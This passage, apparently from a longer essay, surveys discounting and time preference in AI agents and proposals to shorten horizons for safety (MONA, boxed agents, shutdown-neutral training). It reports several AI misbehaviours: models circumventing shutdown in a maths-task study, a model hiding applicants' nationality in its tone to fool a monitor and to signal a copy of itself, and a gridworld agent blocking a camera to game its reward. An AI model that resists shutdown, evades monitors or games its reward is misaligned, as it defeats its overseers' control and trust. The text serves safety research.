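The process around an algorithm may take the future into account even if the algorithm itself ignores it completely. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with agents that had a γ of 0. Each agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
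|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. With γ = 0 it should always defect, and a standard learning algorithm did learn to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. Many agents learn side by side, and at regular intervals the program ranks them by their reward at the interval's last step and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated the step before, so it tends to get 0 at that last step, while an agent that usually defects gets −0.5. The cooperators therefore get copied, and cooperation can spread even though every agent learns with γ = 0. This happened more often with large populations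 and short intervals.

Each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so these agents could not represent the next step, plan for it or give it any weight. Their patient behavior came from the selection process.

An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. With γ = 0 and no selection, three of five runs kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This happens because an agent that seldom changes its action sees a biased sample of rewards. Suppose it repeats its previous move nine times out of ten. Cooperating then earns 0 nine times and −1 once, for an average of −0.1. Defecting earns −0.5 nine times and 0.5 once, for an average of −0.4. The agent therefore estimates a higher reward for cooperating, although defecting would have earned a higher reward at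 every step.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of one agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent to arrive, so cooperating no longer helps an agent outrank the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with only ten agents.

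Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news service, and didn't solve the problem there. Programs had to predict which articles users would click on. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw gradually left. Population-based training improved the predictions faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. A program can raise its accuracy by making its users more predictable, and population-based training favoured programs that did so.

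How much this matters for language models depends on whether their actions can affect their later scores. If every episode is a new mathematics problem, actions in one episode don't affect scores in the next, so selection can't favor patience. But if a company kept whichever version of a chatbot had the most returning users after a month, it would be selecting for effects that appear weeks later, even if each conversation lasted only five minutes. The discount factor γ in the training code would not reflect this selection.

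### Patient on one test, impatient on another

Researchers usually measure a person's discount rate by offering choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a standard questionnaire of 27 such choices. The answers are used to estimate κ, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount function, measured here per day. The human figures for comparison come from a 1999 study of heroin patients and a control group.

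| Who answered | κ | Value today of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $57 |
| Control group | 0.013 | $72 |
| Qwen3-4B, answering as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | $89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 |
| Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model | 0.0016 | $95 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarise the models' discount rates as 3 to 8 times lower than the control group's. The lower end of that range matches the model playing a heroin patient. Without that role, the rates were about 5 to 8 times lower.

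A second method gave the opposite result: both models looked less patient than the control group. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 questions, with a median κ of 0.018. Qwen3-8B had one on only 8, with a median of 0.057. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $65 today to Qwen3-4B and $37 to Qwen3-8B. The comparison is imperfect because the control group answered only the fixed questions. Familiarity might also have affected the models' answers to those questions, since the questionnaire dates from 1999 and may well appear in their training text.

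Asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't make their preferences steadier. Qwen3-4B turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, citing the usefulness of immediate access to money. That choice implies a κ above 2.7, about 200 times the control group's. Playing a heroin patient, the same model preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, saying that waiting might help with impulse control.

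An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), also found steep discounting. It gave nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. Only three passed a basic check that they valued money less the later it came and preferred some money to none. Those three all discounted more steeply than people do.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues got both results from the same two Qwen models by changing the method. The difference between the studies may therefore be due more to their questions than to models becoming more patient between 2024 and 2026.

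### Investments that cannot pay in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models 960 investment questions each. Each question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most questions stated a time horizon. When that horizon was one, two or five years, only the six-month option could pay in time. The table shows how often three of the models chose the ten-year option.

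| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| None | 96% | 94% | 88% |

At one to five years, the Qwen model, the study's main subject, nearly always picked whichever option came first, which makes it seem undecided. At two years, swapping the order changed its answer every time. The size of the later payment made almost no difference.

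If a question sets a time horizon and a model chooses an investment that can't pay out within it, the model has either overlooked the horizon or failed to work out what follows from it. The choice is therefore not evidence of patience. When only one option could pay out in time, several leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose it in 95–100% of cases. Most of the open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time.

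Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models succeeded by using a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", because their answers switch from one option to the other at exactly ten years. The switch is weak evidence by itself, because the later option always paid after ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would switch there too. Better evidence is that the order of the options began to affect the smaller Claude models' answers at 20 and 50 years, when both options could pay. Moving the later payment to three years would separate the two explanations, since a model using the ten-year rule would then answer the five-year questions incorrectly.

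The questions without a stated horizon come closer to measuring a preference. Taking $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months makes sense for anyone who discounts by less than about 18% a year. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and the two larger sums every time, as an agent that weighs the amount against the delay would. The order of the options also explains why Claude Haiku 4.5 looked balanced, with 62% of its answers for the later option. It chose the later option every time it came second and 23% of the time it came first.

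### Finding and changing the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. They replaced activity in one run with activity from another, as Jenner and colleagues did with the chess network. The results pointed to the upper half of the network, especially the 24th attention layer. A probe at layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term answers with 99.2% accuracy.

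They then tried to control the preference by adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity. This worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the probe was most accurate. The strongest setting in the main tests multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. When asked for advice on an organisation's problems, the model talked more about resilience and a shared vision if pushed toward the long term, and more about deadlines and urgent steps if pushed toward the short term. Stronger pushes made the text incoherent.

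The researchers changed the kind of answer the model gave. The experiments don't show that the model became more or less patient in general, because the researchers tested the method on paired answers and open-ended advice, not on the money questions. A model that writes more about the long term may only have changed topic. The same layers also contain other information, such as whether earlier steps in a calculation had errors.

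### The shape of the discount curve

The studies so far mostly measure how steeply models discount, but the shape of the discount curve also matters, because hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plans. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and a constant discount factor γ poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better, although the main analysis leaves out models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

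Hyperbolic discounting doesn't by itself imply that an agent places considerable weight on the future, although *Utility Engineering* draws that conclusion about larger models. A hyperbolic agent with a κ of 1 per month gives a reward five years away less than 2% of its full weight, while an agent with a constant monthly γ of 0.99 gives it 55%. People's discounting is also roughly hyperbolic, so larger models may simply be better at reproducing a human pattern.

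The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4o would reverse its preferences, because the earlier payment was always available immediately. To test for a reversal, researchers would have to offer a choice between two future payments, such as $1,000 in 12 months and a larger sum in 18 months, and then ask again as if 12 months had passed.

Some models don't produce a sensible discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays. Suppose an agent values $100 today, $120 in one month and $110 in six months equally. It would then prefer $111 in six months to $119 in one month. No discount function whose weights fall with delay can produce that preference. The larger Qwen3-8B did require more compensation for longer delays, though it discounted very little over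 short ones.

This result is surprising because the model reasoned before answering, and in Tak and colleagues' other tests, reasoning made models follow the four VNM axioms more consistently. An agent can therefore do fairly well on general tests of rational choice and still treat time strangely.

### Telling a model to be patient

A user might hope to set a model's unstable time preference with an instruction. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models. Each model received a list of eight choices between small sums at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and named the first choice at which it would switch to the later sum. The researchers converted its answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the same model's discount factors when told to be future-oriented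 and when told to be present-oriented could differ by at most 0.33.

Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to that difference. When instructed to think of the future, GPT-4o sometimes discounted more instead of less. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer whatever the instruction, while the answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model were so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random numbers. These results may be partly due to the task, since a model that answers with a single number has no room to work through eight choices.

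The two models that responded to instructions also responded to roles. They waited longer for money when answering as a finance minister and took it sooner when asked to imagine living through a disaster. Naming a country made no clear difference. When told to act as an AI, they tended to favour later rewards. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions much better. But the results show that a model's discount rate can change with its role, so a single measured rate describes the model together with its prompt.

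### What choices about imaginary money reveal

The model received no payment in any of these experiments. Whether that matters depends on how the model will be used. If people ask it how to invest their savings, its answers to questions about savings are the behaviour that matters, and unstable answers are a fault. The results are much weaker evidence about how a coding agent will choose between a quick repair and a lasting one.

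Money is an awkward way to measure patience, even in people. Someone who can borrow and lend at 5% should take $110 next year over $100 today, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $104 against it now. A sensible answer therefore depends on interest rates as well as patience. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that there is no agreed rational rate. A language model has no bank account and nothing to buy, so its answers may be predictions of what a sensible person would say.

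It is also unclear whose preference the answer expresses. Ross and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to play a teenager or a pensioner changed its attitude to losses differently from asking it to advise one. They didn't run this comparison for delays, but the effects of roles in the other studies suggest that answers about delays have the same problem.

These questions can't settle the disagreement between Shah and those who expect longer horizons. A model that chooses $300,000 in ten years does so in an episode that ends when it finishes its answer. A model whose only goal was a high score in that episode would still choose the $300,000 if it expected a grader to approve, and a model with a goal ten years away might choose the $20,000 if it expected the grader to approve of that instead.

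A more informative test would give the agent a choice with consequences for its own work. In a task like the workshop, where an agent can sell now or upgrade for later, researchers could vary the delay and the size of the later benefit. They could also give the agent extra help with planning to check whether it is impatient or has failed to look ahead. To test whether it cares about what happens after the episode, they could let it give up part of its score for a benefit that arrives afterwards, such as notes that would help whoever takes over the project. An agent that cared only about its score wouldn't make this trade. One that did might have a long horizon, or it might have learned that good programmers leave notes, so the researchers would need to offer later benefits that ordinary good work habits wouldn't lead it to provide.

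## Shortening an agent's horizon to make it safer

Resisting shutdown, hoarding resources and deceiving people usually require an agent to give something up now for a later benefit, so an agent that gives little weight to later results has less reason to do these things. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs. Someone is about to switch it off, and it can disable the switch by giving up 20 units of reward now. If its discount factor γ is 0.9, running forever is worth only 10, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If γ is 0.99, running forever is worth 100, so it disables the switch.

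Some researchers propose making an agent care only about what happens within one step or one episode. Others would let it plan any distance ahead but remove its preference for running longer.

### Power and patience

Some goals make shutdown attractive, so Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best policy does under most goals. They define the *power* of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. To calculate it, one draws reward functions at random, finds the best possible return from the state under each, and averages the results:

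POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best discounted return from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on. Shutting down puts it in a state, Off, that it can never leave. Staying on takes it to a hub, from which it can go to any of three other final states, A, B or C. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

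Staying on is better if

R(Off) < (1−γ) × R(hub) + γ × (highest of R(A), R(B) and R(C))

The right-hand side averages (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which equals 1/2 + γ/4. Because R(Off) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this average is the probability that staying on is better.

| γ | Probability that staying on is better |
|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| near 1 | 75% |

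An agent with γ near 0 compares only the rewards of Off and the hub, so shutdown is best for it in half of cases. For an agent with γ near 1, the single step in the hub hardly matters, so shutdown is best only if Off has the highest reward of the four final states. If the hub led to 999 final states, staying on would be best in 99.9% of cases for the agent with γ near 1, but still in only about half for the agent with γ near 0.

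Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. It applies to any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Policies with the highest average reward avoid any given final state in at least as many of these arrangements as they end up there, provided the agent could settle somewhere else. In the example, if the four final states have different rewards, staying on is best in 18 of the 24 ways of arranging them. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open.

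The theorem concerns average reward, but a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward. If staying on gives a strictly higher average reward than shutting down, it also gives a higher discounted reward for every discount factor γ close enough to 1.

This result is about avoiding irreversible losses, and it gives less support to the idea that patient agents will rush to gather resources. Turner and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step each way, the power of the two states differs by at most 1−γ, so the difference vanishes at γ = 1. An agent that doesn't discount keeps the most power it can have by staying where it is, because it can still reach later everything it could reach now, and delay doesn't reduce the value of its rewards. In the example, the starting position has a power of 4/5 at γ = 1, since all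 four final states are still reachable. Moving to the hub lowers the agent's power to 3/4.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that with γ near 1, the best policies would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. That could well happen if somebody else might take the resources first, since the agent could then lose them by waiting. The theorem doesn't cover such competition.

### Trained agents and random rewards

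Developers don't choose rewards at random, and training rarely produces optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points but expect their main conclusions to hold. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) gives a reason to think they do.

Training constrains an agent's reward function only in the situations the agent meets, so many reward functions fit its behaviour in training equally well. Suppose the agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down, and it has learned a reward function that favours doing so. Swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another unfamiliar state, one the agent can keep returning to, gives a function that fits the training just as well but favours staying on if γ is high enough. With ten such states, there are ten reward functions that favour staying on for every one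 that favours shutting down.

This makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce each of these functions. Thorstad (2026) finds that implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Language models also carry what they learn into new situations, so a model that has learned to respect requests to stop may well respect an unfamiliar request.

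Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that something useful for most goals may still not be worth what an agent would have to do to get it. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

Thorstad is right that counting reward functions doesn't tell us how likely a trained agent is to resist shutdown. The same problem affected the prediction that most AIs would be time-inconsistent because most discount functions are. But the effect of γ doesn't depend on such counts. If an agent values what it could achieve by staying on, a higher γ makes it more patient, and so willing to give up more to stay on.

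Experiments with language models show that resisting shutdown doesn't require much patience. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

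These results may reflect unclear instructions more than a wish to survive. If a model did resist in order to finish the problems, a horizon that ended with the task would not have removed that motive, and a shorter one would have been needed.

### Approval in place of foresight

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a horizon of a single step. They want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later gain.

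Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA works differently:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The training algorithm scores the action by its immediate reward plus this approval, and ignores all later rewards.

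The agent therefore trains with γ = 0 but can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, if the overseer can see why they help.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a program and earned a score for their correctness. It then wrote the program and earned a score for passing the tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 1 for correctness, and the program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they bring a total of 2 instead of 1.6. MONA trains the first step only on that step's score, which is 1 either way, so the model has no incentive to write easy tests.

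The model given ordinary training wrote simple tests and earned a higher measured reward, but its programs did worse than the MONA model's on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

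With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. The monitor almost never objected. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its score.

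Both experiments had only two steps, so a third used a longer task in a small grid world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. If the agent blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes in and score twice. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of error, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

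### An episode closed off from the world

The *boxed myopic agent*, a design by Michael Cohen and colleagues, can plan through a whole episode, but its objective covers nothing after the episode ends. The episode is closed off from the outside world.

Suppose a person works with the agent in a sealed room for an afternoon and rewards it for useful answers, and opening the door ends the episode. Anything the agent causes outside the room happens too late to affect its return, so it has nothing to gain from outside money, computing power or allies, however well it plans.

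The design needs both the sealed room and the short horizon. An agent that cared only about the current afternoon but had an internet connection could still hire help or break into a computer before evening. If the agent were sealed in but cared about next year, it could persuade the person in the room to do something for it after they left.

### Agents that don't mind when they stop

A simpler way to limit an agent's concern for the future would be to give it a shutdown timer, a goal that makes it prefer to shut down after a set time. But Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that there may be no period that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

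Thornley's own proposal is that the agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. The proposal has no cut-off. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. Suppose a short run brings 2 coins and a long one brings 4 or 5. The agent prefers the long run with 5 to the long run with 4, but has no preference between the short run and either of them. If it valued the short run as much as the long run with 4, it would have to prefer the long run with 5 to the short run. The agent's preferences are therefore *incomplete*, meaning that they don't rank some pairs of options, even as equals, so no utility function can represent them.

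To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues put it through the same situation many times and reduce its reward for repeating a run length it has already chosen often. In the *i*th run, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best result earn the same at every length, so a long run has no advantage from offering more coins.

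The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. The table shows its expected total over 32 runs with λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if it always collects the most it can.

| How often the agent chooses the long run | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| always | 15.9 |
| 80% of the time | 27.6 |
| half the time | 32.7 |

Choosing at random is therefore the best policy. This need not teach the agent to resist shutdown half the time, because a real agent rarely chooses the length of its run outright, and its actions only change the probabilities of various lengths.

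*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that the trained preferences, together with some other conditions, imply that in such cases the agent compares its options at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. It acts as if it could not affect when it stops, so it doesn't give anything up to delay or hasten shutdown.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to new situations. In small grid worlds, agents could press a button that gave them more time. On unfamiliar grids, agents trained with the new reward collected 74% of the coins available for the run length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinarily trained agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing run lengths at random kept the agents with the new reward from overfitting.

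An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the test to two language models with about 8 billion parameters each. After training on 2,048 prompts that offered good and bad results from short and long runs, the models chose the good short run and the good long run about equally often.

The harder test used situations that weren't part of training. In one, a model drafts a speech for a mayor and can spend some effort to change its chances of being shut down early.

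| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 4 | 9 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 3 | 8 | 70% | 6.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score should accept the one-point deduction, but one that follows Thornley's rule should refuse it, because the deduction lowers the score no matter when shutdown happens. The next table gives the results for 500 such prompts.

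| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts on which paying was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training had a clear effect, but a model that pays 23% or 30% of the time still doesn't follow the rule. An agent with a 23% chance of paying each time it faced such a choice would have a 93% chance of paying at least once in ten choices.

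Further tests suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen usually changed its chances of shutdown when that improved the score at every length, as the rule requires. Llama became reluctant to change its chances even then, so it may have learned simply to avoid options that affect shutdown. That would also make it safer, but it isn't the preference the training was meant to teach.

### What each design gives up

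MONA inherently earns less measured reward than ordinary training. This helps when the measured reward is misleading, as in the coding experiment, but when the reward is accurate, the agent misses good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and prefer closer monitoring instead.

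The boxed agent gives up more, because it can't act in the world at all. It can explain how to repair a program, but someone else has to install the repair and test it. The agent also can't learn from the result until a later episode at the earliest.

The drawback of Thornley's proposal is harder to see, because the researchers' measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best result for the run length it chose. Suppose a short run offers 2 coins and a long one 400. An agent that chooses each half the time averages 201 coins instead of 400, but gets a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad objects that this loss can grow without limit, and that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them.

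Thornley and colleagues don't use the total number of coins as their measure because an agent that maximised it would always prefer the longer run, and so might resist shutdown. The agent chooses randomly between lengths in the training situations, but needn't do so when it has only partial influence over its shutdown. Following the rule still has drawbacks. In the speech example, the agent loses half a point on average. A research agent following the rule wouldn't spend an hour securing another week of computing time, even if it could, so people would have to notice the need and provide the time. Cullen and colleagues leave measuring such agents' overall performance to future work.

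### How foresight comes back

MONA removes foresight from the training algorithm and relies on the overseer's foresight instead, so its safety depends on where the overseer's judgement comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and approval was based on the result. The hack returned because the model being trained soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its writing.

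Farquhar and colleagues therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without any information about how it turned out. They rank several ways of producing this approval by safety. One of the safest is for overseers to predict how useful the action will be. A riskier one is to ask a prediction market, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it comes from cheating. The riskiest is for an overseer to watch the whole task and pass back the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

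This leaves developers with a tradeoff, because feedback about real outcomes would also correct an overseer's mistakes. Without it, an overseer who wrongly believes a step is useful will keep approving it.

Foresight can also come from outside the shortened step or episode. The agents that Krueger and colleagues trained with γ = 0 learned to cooperate because an outer loop selected the ones with better results. Similarly, choosing between versions of a boxed agent by their later results would favour versions whose actions have effects beyond the episode. Notes can also carry a plan from one episode to the next. Anthropic's engineers got their coding agent to do a long job by starting fresh sessions with a handover note, and a series of short-sighted sessions could pursue a long-term project in the same way if each one followed the notes.

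A model may also have long-term goals before the short-sighted training begins. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would add. If a model has learned from human text to act as a character who would carry out a hack over several steps, MONA may not remove that character. The dispute between Shah and those who expect longer learned horizons matters most here. Shortening the horizon of training rewards should work well if models mainly learn goals that end with the episode, but if they already have longer-term goals, it may only teach them to behave well one step at a time.

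Thornley's proposal is meant for that situation. The agent may keep long-term goals, even bad ones, as long as it doesn't care how long it runs. It is uncertain whether this neutrality lasts outside training. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to instil than good values, because it is a simple condition and developers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the worry that it may prove just as hard to instil, which would make it a poor safeguard for cases where developers fail to instil good values. The results for Llama show that a model can learn a similar rule instead.

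### Harm within a short horizon

An agent with a short horizon can still do a lot of damage in a single step. The coding model in the MONA experiment could cheat in one step by writing a program that recognised the test cases and returned the stored answers. MONA also doesn't stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear, since each flattering reply earns its reward immediately. An agent can even use its single step to mislead the overseer by making a bad action look useful.

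Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge reliably and too small to cause unacceptable harm. They admit that nobody knows how small that would be for a system far more capable than people. Even a single command may be too large a step on a computer that controls a power station.

In the sealed room, the agent can do harm mainly through its answers and the person who hears them. It has reason to please or mislead that person before the door opens, but no reason to plan or prevent a disaster next year. If an answer with a dangerous mistake earns the same reward as a sound one, the agent has no preference between them.

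A general drawback of short horizons is that they remove an agent's concern for distant harm along with its interest in distant gains. A coding agent that counts only today's results has no reason to work toward taking over a company in ten years, but it would also be indifferent to leaving a security hole that somebody exploits next week. Knowing when an interaction will end can also make an agent reckless. This may have happened in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, where GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. An overseer's approval can restore some concern for later harm, but only for harm that the overseer foresees.

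Thornley's proposal doesn't cut off later results within a run, so its agents can still care about what happens next week. Its weakness is that it is only meant to make agents allow shutdown. An agent with a harmful goal will pursue that goal until someone notices and shuts the agent down, so allowing shutdown helps only if the harm is slow enough to stop.

### Pressure to build longer-horizon agents

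If safer agents accomplish less, developers have a reason to build less safe ones. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions, the company added safeguards and continued long runs. Developers may have less reason to avoid Thornley's proposal, because it allows long tasks and required only modest extra training in the experiments. But a company whose agents secure their own computing time would still have an advantage over one whose agents don't.

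Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that any sufficiently capable agent that plans over the long term has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. They propose that governments ban developers from building such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

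The case for a ban before testing depends on the claim that tests will fail. That is plausible for an agent capable enough to recognise a test and patient enough to behave well until it is over. It is less plausible for less capable systems, because developers have often caught them trying to get around restrictions. The proposal therefore needs a way to tell when an agent has become capable enough to fall under the ban, which also depends on tests.

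A regulator would also have to decide what counts as long-term planning. An inspector could read the discount factor and episode length in the training code, but the model may have learned a longer horizon than those settings imply. Limits on planning depth or on METR's task-completion time horizon wouldn't solve this problem, because neither quantity measures how much an agent values later results.

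*Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. This is easier to check, since a log shows how long an agent has worked without a person's approval. Limiting the length of these sequences would give people regular chances to intervene, whatever the agent values. It would not make the agent short-sighted, and developers could weaken the limit by having someone approve each new session without reading what the agent did in the last one.
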